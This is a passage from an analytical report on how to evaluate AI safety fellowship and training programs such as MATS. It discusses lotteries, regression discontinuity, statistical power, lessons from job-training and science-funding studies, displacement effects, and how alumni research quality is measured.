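A lottery avoids the need to model scores. The program chooses more qualified finalists than it has places for, then picks participants from among them at random. Without the program, winners and losers would on average have entered the field at the same rate, so any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance. The evaluator should compare all winners with all losers, including winners who decline, because leaving people out could make the groups differ systematically.

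One commenter on the audit thought it harsh that the top applicant could lose a place by chance in a lottery. Another replied that the ranking of the best applicants is mostly noise, and that a lottery could be fair if the program explained it in advance. The evidence on admissions scores supports the second view for applicants whose scores are close, but not for those whose scores are far apart.

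A program could therefore admit its clear favourites as usual and draw lots only for the last places. At MATS, for example, each mentor could name two equally acceptable candidates for their final place, and a lottery would choose between them. With 40 mentors, each round would produce 40 winners and 40 losers, and every mentor would still get someone they had chosen.

### The 2026 proposal

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study based on past admissions scores that programs already hold. An evaluator would use LinkedIn, conference proceedings and other public sources to find out who was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, so nobody would have to answer a survey. Publications would be a secondary outcome. Most programs are too small to study alone, so she would prefer to pool several, which would give an average effect without showing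 which programs worked best.

Applicants gave their information for an admissions decision, not for research on their careers. Thomas-Walters says that programs would need either new consent or a documented assessment that they have a legitimate interest in using the information for research. They should also replace names with codes and not report any individual's results. A consent checkbox on future application forms would make later studies easier.

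One commenter worried that a program could run the analysis privately and share its data only if it liked the result. To prevent this, an independent evaluator could publish the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone links applicants' scores to their careers. The people classifying jobs also shouldn't know who got in. Fellows usually list the fellowship on LinkedIn, so someone else would have to remove that entry first.

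### Whether the records fit the design

In summer 2026, MATS had only one central cutoff, which determined who could apply to mentors, and it wasn't strict. MATS let some people through because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked about 11% of this group (excluding those recommended only for Neel Nanda's stream), compared with about 19% of people who advanced normally.

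The bigger problem is that only about 16% of the people who passed this cutoff and reached the mentor stage were offered a place. If being offered a place raises entry into the field by 15 percentage points, passing the cutoff raises it by only about 2.4 points. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 7,000 people in each group, even if a lottery decided who passed.

The more useful cutoff is the point on each stream's list where offers stop. An evaluator could treat each stream as a small study and combine the results. But according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, streams rank only about 5 to 15 applicants, too few to estimate a slope on each side of the cutoff. Someone who gets no offer from one stream may also get a place in another. Comparing people who received offers with people on the same stream's waiting list would be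 more practical, although those with offers would probably still be somewhat stronger.

Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally, and its 18-month outcomes won't be available until late 2027. An evaluator starting now would have to use earlier rounds, in which streams did most of the reviewing, and would depend on whatever scores and rankings the streams had kept.

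Rejection is often temporary. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that of the 188 applicants whom mentors ranked and who said whether they had applied to MATS before, 86 had. Nearly half of these applicants might therefore have been in an earlier round's comparison group. Other applicants who narrowly miss out will go to ARENA or LASR. If half of the comparison group gets equally good training elsewhere, the comparison will show only about half of the effect of training compared with no training. That smaller figure is still the right one for a decision about a single grant. Evaluators should record every later program that people in both groups attend, and measure outcomes from each person's first borderline decision.

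A commenter with technical hiring experience raised another concern, that panel members can use the same label for different criteria and that definitions drift as the panel changes. In one failed hiring round, the final scores hid interviewers' disagreement about what made a strong candidate. Such inconsistency would seriously weaken a matched comparison, because two people with the same score might not be alike. It matters less for regression discontinuity, which needs only a score that determined the decision. A study that pools several rounds should measure each score from that round's cutoff rather than treat a 7 in one year as equal to a 7 in another.

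### How many people a study needs

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. For two groups of n people and a base rate p, the smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Regression discontinuity needs several times as many people, because applicants with high scores are also the ones who get offers, and the analysis has to separate the two effects. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs about four times as many. With the same number of people, the smallest difference it can detect is twice as large. The table assumes a base rate near 50%.

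| People in each group | Lottery or simple comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 points | 72 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 400 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 10 points |

In the summer 2026 round, MATS's 126 offers and 63 waiting-list places would be enough to detect a difference of about 22 points. Three rounds of that size could detect a difference of about 12 points. A regression discontinuity study would need about 700 people close to the cutoff on each side to detect a 15-point effect, and even several programs combined might not have that many.

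Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend that large conferences choose about 60 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a difference of 36 percentage points or more in a yes-or-no outcome such as changing jobs. The experiment would be much more useful if organisers repeated it at several conferences.

A small study can still be informative if readers look at the range of plausible effects. Suppose each group has 100 people and the gap in entry rates is 8 points. The 95% range runs from about −6 to +22, so the result isn't significant, but that doesn't mean the program doesn't work. A funder who needed an increase of at least 25 points to justify the cost would have good reason to stop funding the program, while one who needed only 5 points would have learned little.

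### The debate with Kidd

Kidd objected mainly to a more drastic proposal, from a commenter with a background in global health, that MATS randomise one round among its best applicants. He replied that every cohort matters because, by his estimate, so little time is left, and that even slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. MATS also can't make its volunteer mentors accept fellows they haven't chosen.

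Both points are good reasons not to run a lottery over the whole applicant pool, but they are much weaker reasons not to run one between two people whom a mentor considers equally good. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, neither applies to a retrospective study, because such a study would not change who gets in or whom any mentor works with.

Kidd added that the most valuable results, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. If he is right about how little time is left, that delay would be a real drawback for a new trial, but enough time has already passed to look for these results among people who applied in 2024. He suggested that experts could judge fellows' research at the end of the program as an earlier indicator. Estimating an effect this way would also require asking rejected applicants for recent work.

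In another comment, Kidd argued that an independent evaluation would require serious expertise in AI safety strategy, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk and the available proxies may mislead. This is a strong objection to measuring the full value of MATS from job records, but a weaker one to counting how many narrowly rejected applicants found safety jobs, which mostly requires a clear definition and careful tracing.

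Near-miss studies can't answer the ML4Good rater's objection that a few exceptional fellows produce most of the value. The rater agreed that the 15th and 16th applicants probably differ little, but no rejected applicant is comparable to the top three. If Thomas-Walters is right that the strongest applicants need the least help, the program may have its largest effect on people near the cutoff. No data support that, and a near-miss study can't provide any. It can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the program should exist.

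Strong applicants who couldn't attend for reasons unrelated to ability might offer some evidence about a program's effect on the strongest participants. Someone who missed a fellowship because of a visa refusal is a better comparison than someone who declined a place, because the person who declined may have had a better offer. Each round would have few such applicants, and a visa refusal could itself limit where they worked afterwards.

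Thomas-Walters also argued that Kidd's emphasis on acceleration makes a threshold study easier, because the evaluator can compare how long each group took to find a first role. For example, if the share working in the field is 20 percentage points higher among admitted applicants for 12 months and the near-misses then catch up, the program has added an average of 2.4 months of work per admitted applicant (0.2 × 12). An evaluator who checked only at 18 months would find no difference between the groups.

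### What employers would have done otherwise

Even a perfect lottery can't rule out displacement, in which fellows take jobs that others would have filled. If 20 equally good people are competing for ten jobs, a fellowship admits ten of them at random, and employers prefer fellows, then all ten fellows will be hired and none of the others will. The measured effect would be 100 percentage points, but the field would have had ten workers without the fellowship too. The comparison can also understate a program's effect. If a fellow founds an organisation that hires several rejected applicants, the gap between the groups shrinks even though the field has grown.

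Employers know more than applicants do about who would otherwise have filled a job. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, each time they make a hire, what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied and who the other finalists were. She would also examine how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply for each kind of role, and why searches fail.

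Managers may exaggerate how much better their choice was than the runner-up, so their answers would need checking, and interview scores recorded before the decision would help with that. An evaluator should also find out what happened to the runner-up. If the runner-up was just as good and left the field, hiring the fellow added nobody to it. If the runner-up instead took another AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field still grew by one.

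## Trials and natural experiments in job training, education and science funding

None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit has published a comparison group, so nobody can check how accurate their simpler figures are. Researchers in other fields can sometimes check such figures by comparing a cruder estimate with the result of a randomised trial of the same program. They have also followed people who narrowly missed a grant, and people who competed for jobs with those a program had helped.

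### LaLonde's test

The best-known check uses the trial of National Supported Work, whose participants were poor judges of how much it had helped them. In the mid-1970s, the program guaranteed 9 to 18 months of work to people with very poor job prospects. Administrators at ten American sites randomly assigned qualified applicants to the program or a control group. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used the applicants' later earnings as a benchmark. The program raised women's annual earnings by $851 and men's by $886.

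He then ignored the control group and tried to reproduce those figures by comparing trainees with people from two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have to. The table shows some of his estimates for men.

| Method | Trial's control group | Household heads under 55 | Workers under 55 | Poor men out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in later earnings | +$886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | −$1,300 |
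| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | +$798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | +$224 |
| Gap in earnings growth since 1975 | +$847 | +$425 | +$1,714 | −$1,637 |
| Gap in later earnings, adjusted for everything recorded | +$662 | −$1,228 | −$805 | +$1,466 |

The choice of method makes little difference when the trainees are compared with the trial's own controls, because random assignment had already made the groups alike. Estimates that use the survey groups instead vary widely with the economist's choices. The household heads had earned about $19,000 in 1975, six times as much as the trainees, so the raw comparison makes the program appear to have greatly reduced earnings. Limiting the comparison to poor men who were out of work removes most of that gap, but the estimates still range from a loss of $1,637 to a gain of $1,466.

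The comparisons of earnings growth look fairly good for the first two survey groups, but LaLonde doubted that an economist would have reported them. The trainees were younger than the survey groups and their earnings had recently fallen, so their earnings could have been expected to grow faster even without the program. Adjusting for age turned the estimated gain of $425 into a loss of $749.

One of his comparisons for women is more worrying because nothing about it looked wrong. He compared the trainees with 118 women from a survey who had been on welfare in 1975 and weren't working in 1976. The two groups were similar in schooling and race and had earned almost the same in 1975. Every method gave an effect of about $3,000, roughly three and a half times the true one. By 1979, earnings had risen by $2,942 in the trial's control group but by only $665 among the survey women. The survey women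 were older on average and, unlike the control group, hadn't applied for a job program.

An evaluator of an AI safety fellowship could make the same mistake by comparing fellows with machine-learning graduates who have similar CVs but never applied. Rejected applicants are a much better comparison group to start with.

### Earnings that were about to recover

Men who entered National Supported Work had earned an average of $2,860 two years before training and $1,472 the year before. Economists call this common drop in earnings before training "Ashenfelter's dip", after Orley Ashenfelter.

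Ashenfelter (2014), in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, recalls that his office linked training records to Social Security earnings and compared the trainees' change in earnings with that of a random sample of workers. This was the origin of difference-in-differences. But trainees' earnings had dropped sharply before they enrolled, so the estimated effect depended on which earlier period he used as the baseline. He concluded that only randomisation would give a credible estimate, but proposing it was very controversial at the time.

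A trial's control group shows how earnings change after the dip in earnings for people who apply but don't get into the program. Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, studied the controls from the Job Training Partnership Act experiment. Their average earnings returned to their level before the dip within six months, then rose above it in every group except adult men. An evaluator who compared trainees' earnings before and after the program would have credited the program with that recovery.

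Comparing participants' earnings before and after a program can overstate its effect more than threefold. In LaLonde's figures, women in National Supported Work earned $3,775 more in 1979 than in 1975, but the trial's estimate of the program's effect was $851, or 23% of that increase. Men's earnings rose by $2,910, and the estimated effect was 30% of the increase.

BlueDot credited its 2022 course with about 20 of its 105 new entrants to the field, or 19%. This is close to LaLonde's 23% only by coincidence, because the programs are very different. But the trial makes it more plausible that most of a large rise among applicants would have happened without the program.

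A comparison group doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Smith also had data on eligible people who lived in the same areas and answered the same surveys but hadn't taken part. Difference-in-differences still tended to overstate the program's effect, because the controls' earnings grew after they applied, while most non-participants' earnings didn't. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that changes in whether people were employed, unemployed or outside the labour force explained participation better than earnings did. They suggest that enrolling in training is often a form of job search.

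The same is probably true of many applications to AI safety programs. Someone who has just left an engineering job to look for safety work will be counted as outside the field "before" the program, even though they are already moving into it. Application forms could ask when people began looking for such work and how many jobs and programs they had applied to in the past year. Evaluators could then compare people who were at the same stage of their search.

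### The dispute over matching

Some economists blamed LaLonde's methods and thought better ones would have found the right answer. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes the long argument that followed. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics would be in the program. They then compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores, and their estimate came close to the trial's result.

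Let X stand for the recorded characteristics. In the earlier notation for accepted and rejected applicants, a matched comparison estimates

E(Y₁ | A) − E{ E(Y₀ | R, X) | A }

The second term is the average outcome of the rejected applicants, weighted so that their characteristics match those of the people accepted. No statistical method can guarantee that X includes everything that matters.

Dehejia and Wahba had used only 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees, those whose 1974 earnings they could establish. The trial's estimate for this subgroup was $1,794, about twice the estimate for all the men. Smith and Todd, in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (2005), found that the matched estimates depended heavily on the sample and the variables used to calculate the scores.

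Imbens and Xu tried ten methods on the data, including several based on machine learning. After they removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, the methods mostly gave similar estimates. The estimates from the larger survey clustered around the trial's $1,911. Those from the smaller survey were all negative, while the trial found a gain of $306, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

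They then ran a placebo test, estimating the program's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began, when there could be no effect. The estimate was close to zero with the trial's controls, but every method found a large negative effect with either survey. The trainees evidently differed from the matched men in ways the other variables didn't capture, so the good result with the larger survey may have been luck. Without the trial, an economist would have had no way to know which survey gave the more accurate estimate.

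An evaluator could run the same test on a fellowship by matching fellows to rejected applicants on everything except, say, papers published in the year before they applied, and then checking whether the fellows had published more in that year. If they had, those papers or something related to them affected who got in, and the evaluator should be wary of the main result. Passing the test would be reassuring but not conclusive, since LaLonde's 118 women passed a similar one.

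Matching was even less reliable for identifying who benefited most. In the trial data, Imbens and Xu's estimates for different kinds of men ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. In the full comparison with the larger survey, the estimates ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, even though the average was about right. Kidd and Thomas-Walters disagree about whether the strongest fellows gain the most or the least, and a matched comparison would be a poor way to settle that disagreement.

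Matching can work well when the records are good. Imbens and Xu cite a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings data from before each win and passed its placebo tests. Many applicants' LinkedIn profiles go back at least that far, but they only list jobs and don't show how determined an applicant was to work on AI safety.

Discarding poor matches also reduces precision less than one might expect. With 185 trainees and 15,922 survey members, keeping only the 185 best matches widens the margin of error by about 40%. Imbens and Xu put it at 30%, but the formula they give implies 40%. MATS could leave most of the 2,077 people it turned away in summer 2026 out of the comparison group and lose little precision.

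### Trials that screened applicants first

The closest parallel to a selective fellowship is sector-focused training, which prepares low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. Providers screen applicants, then teach occupational and soft skills and offer other support. In several trials, evaluators randomised applicants who had passed the screening. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training raised earnings by 12 to 34%. An earlier version gave a range of 11 to 40%.

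Choosing strong applicants would have raised both groups' earnings without changing the gap between them, so a trial of the invented program that taught its fellows nothing and placed 74% of them would have shown no effect. But the trials can't show whether screening makes training work better, because they randomised only applicants who passed the screening.

Katz and colleagues studied why one of the trials, WorkAdvance, raised earnings. They found that people earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations, not just because more of them had jobs. The training seemed to work mostly by giving people certifiable skills that they could take to any employer, and by helping people without a conventional background get into well-paid sectors. Firms are reluctant to pay for training in transferable skills because a rival may hire the worker away.

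Fellowships could work similarly. Most fellows could find some job without MATS, so the effect to look for is a change in the kind of work they do. Small safety organisations may also be reluctant to train junior researchers who could soon leave for a frontier lab, which would be a reason for philanthropists to fund the training instead.

*Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the WorkAdvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that the three-year results showed gains could last beyond two years and sometimes grew after that. An 18-month follow-up of fellows might therefore measure only part of the benefit.

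WorkAdvance enrolled 2,564 people at four providers over two years. If they were split evenly between treatment and control groups, a trial of that size could detect a difference as small as about 5.5 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome. MATS had 108 fellows in summer 2026. A trial comparing them with an equal number of applicants turned down by lottery could only detect a difference of 19 points or more. MATS would need about twelve rounds of that size to match WorkAdvance's sample.

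### Students with similar offers

Graduates of selective colleges earn more than other graduates, but the colleges choose students partly for qualities that would help them earn more anyway. Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, dealt with this by matching students who had applied to and been accepted by similar colleges. Admissions staff see essays and references that researchers don't, so two students with the same offers probably made similar impressions on them, though the students may have chosen different colleges.

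Most of the data came from students who were at college in 1976 and reported their earnings in 1995. Those who went to a more selective college earned about as much as matched students who went to a less selective one, but students from low-income families earned more if they had gone to the more selective college.

Dale and Krueger adjusted for the average test score at the colleges each student had applied to, whether or not the student got in, because where people apply partly reflects their ambition and how they rate themselves. *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (Dale and Krueger, 2011) repeated the analysis with Social Security earnings records and added students who had started college in 1989. After adjusting for grades and test scores, students who attended more selective colleges still had a sizeable earnings advantage. It mostly disappeared after also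 adjusting for where students had applied, though not for Black and Hispanic students or those whose parents had little education.

The finding is disputed. *The earnings payoff from attending a selective college* (2017), which also tries to correct for selection, finds large gains four and ten years after graduation in two more recent national surveys. Dale and Krueger also found that the choice of college can matter, since students at colleges with higher tuition went on to earn more. Their method has a weakness because a student who turns down a famous college may have a good reason, such as a scholarship or a better course elsewhere, that could itself raise their earnings.

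AI safety programs could copy the adjustment for applications more easily than the comparison of offers. Only 18 people declined a place at MATS in summer 2026, which is too few for a useful comparison. But any program could ask applicants which other programs they had applied to that season. A person who has sent six applications is probably more determined than someone with the same CV who has sent one, and a comparison based on CVs alone would miss that difference.

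A comparison of offers would also show only whether one program helps more than another, not whether either helps. Every student in Dale and Krueger's main comparison went to some college, so their result doesn't imply that college is worthless. Similarly, if people offered both MATS and LASR did no better when they chose MATS, both programs could still be very useful.

### Just above and below the funding line

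Research funders rank applicants and fund them in order until the money runs out, so evaluators can compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt studied the Veni, a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. They found that people who narrowly won one between 2000 and 2008 were 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018 than people who narrowly lost.

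Applicants just below the line also won only half as much grant money over the following eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less, according to The Scientist's report on the study. Bol also questions whether funders should treat earlier grants as evidence of merit, since this would let a lucky first win lead to others. RoRI reports in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true* that early winners were more likely to win again across several funders and countries.

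A near-miss study of a fellowship could find an equally large gap even if the program contributed little to science overall. Universities have a limited number of professorships. If the fellowship mainly determined which of two equally good candidates got one, it changed their careers without increasing the number of professors.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared applicants who narrowly missed an R01, a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with those who narrowly won one. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. But over the next ten years, the near-miss applicants who stayed published papers with substantially higher impact than the narrow winners did.

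This could happen even if rejection improved nobody, because the average of the near-misses rises if the weakest tenth give up. To test for this, an evaluator can remove the same number of the weakest winners and compare again. Wang and his co-authors conclude that the advantage was too large for such screening to explain, and that the setback seems to have improved the people who persevered. This doesn't imply that rejection is good for a field, because the people who left might also have produced useful work.

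Both studies are reminders that comparing admitted applicants with rejected ones also captures any harm that rejection does. If admission raises a person's chance of entering the field by ten percentage points and rejection lowers a similar person's by five, an evaluator will find a 15-point difference.

A program with many applicants could do a lot of harm this way. If rejection by MATS in summer 2026 led 1% of the 2,077 people it turned away to give up on the field, the field would lose about 21 people. If the program raised its 108 fellows' chances of working in the field by 15 percentage points, the field would gain about 16. The 1% is invented, and many of the rejected applicants had little chance of working in the field anyway. Still, the possible loss is a good reason for programs to write to their strongest rejected applicants and encourage them to apply again, which Bol suggests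 funders do and which would cost almost nothing.

### Money with and without teaching

An accelerator supports new companies for a few months, much as a fellowship supports new researchers. Start-Up Chile, which the Chilean government sponsors, gave each company $40,000, a work visa and free office space without taking a share of the business. According to *Business Accelerators* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2014), outside judges ranked the applicants, and the program chose the top 100 every four months. Some of the chosen companies also got access to mentors.

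*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) used regression discontinuity to estimate the effects of basic services (funding and office space) and entrepreneurship schooling separately. Companies that received schooling on top of the basic services performed significantly better. The basic services alone had no detectable effect, though a real effect may have been too small to detect.

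MATS combines a mentor, a stipend, housing and a community, so comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would measure the combined effect of all four. Some funders also give career-change grants without any teaching. They could compare people who narrowly got a grant with people who narrowly missed one to see whether money makes a difference without a mentor. If the Chilean result applied to researchers, the mentor would matter more than the money. But money may matter more to researchers than to companies, because a company can look for other investors, while a researcher without savings may be unable to start without a grant.

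### Jobs taken from other people

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed a trial in France to measure displacement, which an ordinary trial can't detect. It tested job-placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets, such as cities. The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers assigned to assistance in each market at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly chose the individuals.

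The markets where nobody gets help provide the baseline. In an invented example, 30% of job seekers in those markets find a stable job. In markets where half of job seekers get help, 34% of those helped find one, compared with 28% of the rest.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| People helped and others in the same place | +6 points |
| People helped and job seekers where nobody got help | +4 points |
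| Others and job seekers where nobody got help | −2 points |
| Everyone in the two kinds of place | +1 point |

An ordinary trial would produce only the first row, so its organisers would conclude that helping 50 out of every 100 job seekers had created three jobs, when it had created one.

After eight months, people assigned to the French program were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains didn't last and came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help. This displacement happened mainly where people competed with other educated workers, and where jobs were scarce. They conclude that the program had very little net benefit.

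Junior AI safety research has some of the same features. Applicants are highly educated, and thousands compete for limited places. If a fellowship mainly helps its alumni present themselves to employers, much of its apparent effect may come from alumni getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the French program helped people find existing jobs, while fellowships also teach skills and occasionally produce founders who create jobs for others. But people who gain new skills can still displace other workers. The sector-focused trials compared trainees with controls, so they couldn't detect whether trainees had taken well-paid jobs from people outside the trial.

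Ashenfelter also asks how an evaluator can know whether private employers would have provided a subsidised course anyway. If an AI company would have trained the same people at its own expense, a fellowship saves the company money but adds few researchers to the field.

### What applies to a small, growing field

The warning about before-and-after comparisons applies at least as strongly to AI safety, because the field has been growing quickly. An evaluator should compare fellows with people who applied in the same round, since someone MATS rejected in 2022 faced a much smaller job market than someone it accepted in 2026.

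We can't use the 12 to 34% rise in low-wage workers' earnings, or the 50% advantage of the Dutch grant winners, to predict how many machine-learning graduates a fellowship will bring into AI safety. In academia, people who miss one early opportunity may find few others, so a small initial difference can last for decades. If AI safety organisations keep growing, applicants who narrowly miss a fellowship should have more chances to catch up, and the main effect of a fellowship could be to bring people into the field sooner. But if fellowships grow faster than jobs, an early rejection could matter for much longer.

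Nobody could copy the French design directly, because it needs many separate labour markets and AI safety researchers mostly compete in one international market. A funder could support student groups at randomly chosen universities and measure how many people enter the field from each. But graduates of all those universities would apply to the same few organisations, so the trial would not measure displacement. With so few employers, it is easier to ask about runners-up. An evaluator could interview most of the organisations that hire junior safety researchers, which would be impossible across 235 French labour markets.

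Rare successes are the hardest outcome to study with any of these methods. If 1% of good applicants would found an important organisation without a fellowship and 2% would with one, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. MATS had reported only 446 fellows in total by the time it was recruiting for summer 2026. For cases such as Apollo Research, evaluators will have to rely on people who were involved at the time. They could ask the other founders and the first funders whether they would have gone ahead if Hobbhahn had never joined MATS, and look for emails or grant applications written before he joined.

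## Measures of alumni research quality

Even an exact count of the people a program brought into AI safety gives a weak researcher the same weight as an outstanding one. This matters because many people who run and fund these programs think researchers differ enormously in how useful they are. After the summer 2023 program, a member of the MATS team wrote that the top one to five scholars might plausibly account for most of the program's impact.

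Suppose one fellow in 50 goes on to do work worth 100 units, and everyone else does work worth one. Those 2% of fellows produce about two-thirds of the value, but they count the same as anyone else in a placement rate. Measuring the value directly would also be difficult. A cohort of 50 has a 36% chance of including no such fellow, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of more. Equally good programs could therefore produce cohorts worth 50, 149 or 248 units, and an evaluator would need data from many cohorts to tell whether a difference between programs was due to luck.

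In practice, programs count papers, citations, grants and new organisations, or ask experts for ratings.

### Publications and citations

When recruiting for winter 2027, MATS reported 631 alumni and more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. Its website also lists an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. About a year earlier, MATS had reported 115 papers on the preprint server arXiv, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32.

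These totals are a poor measure of recent fellows' research. In spring 2026, MATS reported about 200 publications and 12,300 citations. By late summer, it had added roughly 15 publications and 4,700 citations. Papers rarely collect hundreds of citations within a few months, so most of the new citations were probably to older work, which would keep raising the citation total for years even if new fellows published nothing.

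Rates for each cohort are more useful. The table combines the 2025 alumni survey with MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), which uses MATS's records of alumni papers. Cohort numbers ending in .1 are for fellows who stayed for an extension.

| Cohort | Published (survey) | Leading conference paper (survey) | Later funding (survey) | Published (MATS records) | Mean citations (MATS records) |
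|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 64% of 11 | 36% | 45% | 62% of 42 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 83% of 12 | 50% | 83% | 94% of 33 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 70% of 10 | 30% | 30% | 70% of 27 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 75% of 20 | 30% | 30% | 80% of 46 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 40% of 15 | 13% | 20% | 48% of 21 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 33% of 18 | 22% | 22% | 63% of 75 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | 14% of 87 | 2.2 |

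The survey samples are small. The 83% for cohort 6.1 is ten people out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 98%, and the 33% for cohort 8.1 is six out of 18, with an interval of 13% to 59%. Cohort 8.1 had also only just finished the main program when MATS surveyed it. By the time of the 2026 analysis, 63% of that cohort had published. Cohort 9.0 had had about six months to publish and cohort 6.0 about two years, so most of the apparent decline is probably because later cohorts had less time to publish.

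In all three pairs, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish than those who didn't. The extra months of paid research presumably helped, but people with a promising project also had more reason to stay. Selection also affects the whole program's rates, because applicants with strong publication records were more likely to publish afterwards.

### What these counts miss

Citations depend partly on how many people work on a topic. A method that thousands of engineers can try on a freely available model will be cited more than an equally good theoretical result that 30 people understand. Evaluators can correct for some of this by comparing each paper with others from the same year and subfield, but a whole subfield can be popular without reducing any risk.

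Acceptance at a leading conference shows that reviewers found a paper sound and new, but not that it makes AI safer. A paper by a MATS fellow on steering the behaviour of the language model Llama 2 won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a computational linguistics conference. The award is good evidence of scientific quality, though a funder concerned about catastrophic risk would still have to decide how much the technique reduces it.

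Fellows also share credit with their mentors. Johannes, a fellow in summer 2022, co-authored *Conditioning Predictive Models* with his mentor, Evan Hubinger, who was a lead author. If Hubinger would have written much the same paper with someone else, the program mainly changed who helped him.

Some useful work never becomes a paper. One alumnus worked as a contractor for METR, evaluating GPT-4 before its release, and others work in government or on safety teams at AI companies. A program that sends people into confidential work will look less productive by publication count than one that sends them into PhDs.

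Later grants to alumni are a different kind of evidence, because a funder has judged the person or project worth paying for. But a salaried researcher may never need a grant, and the survey analysis counts blank answers as no funding. Grants also aren't fully independent evidence of quality when the same few philanthropists fund both the programs and their alumni.

### Ratings by mentors and reviewers

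Mentors can see unpublished work and know who had which idea. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what 56 scholars could achieve. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 16% could found an organisation. Enough time has passed for MATS to check those forecasts against what the scholars have done since.

Mentors now score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) reports that a single general factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in each of four cohorts. If every pair of scores had the same correlation ρ, that factor's share would be

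(1 + 3ρ) / 4

Unrelated scores would give 25%, so the observed shares imply a typical correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of someone affects every score. But good researchers may really be better at most things. Because a fellow's four scores usually come from the same mentor, the data can't distinguish these explanations. A separate rating from a second person who knew the fellow's work could help.

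Mentors do seem to make some distinctions between the qualities they score. A second factor explains another 21% to 23% of the variance, about twice what it would if the scores were all equally correlated. This factor might separate technical ability from commitment to the mission.

Average ratings barely changed across the four cohorts, but the share of fellows rated 8 or higher varied more. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) reports shares of 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. A gap as large as the one between the last two cohorts would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. MATS sees no clear improvement, which is reasonable because different mentors rated different cohorts. Average ratings would also stay steady if mentors judged fellows against their peers, even if every cohort were better than the last. And if mentors mainly wanted good engineers, their ratings could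 stay high while fellows' understanding of AI risk got worse.

MATS also asks reviewers to grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the program. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (MATS, 2026) reports correlations between these grades and mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, or about 0.13 when pooled, with a 95% range of roughly 0 to 0.25. The grades predicted publications no better, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

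Noisy scoring could explain part of this. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent scorings of the same person, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of grades × reliability of ratings)

An observed correlation of 0.13 would imply a true correlation of about 0.43 if both reliabilities were 0.3, but only 0.16 if both were 0.8. In the second case, reviewers and mentors would be valuing largely different things. Having two reviewers grade the same plans and two people rate the same fellows would show which reliability estimate is closer to the truth.

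### Disagreement about which research helps

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb declined to judge research quality because the alignment problem may have no solution and because it is often unclear how much a piece of work contributes to safety rather than to AI capabilities. It instead used publication counts, which it called flawed, and looked for participants who had published on AI only after the camp.

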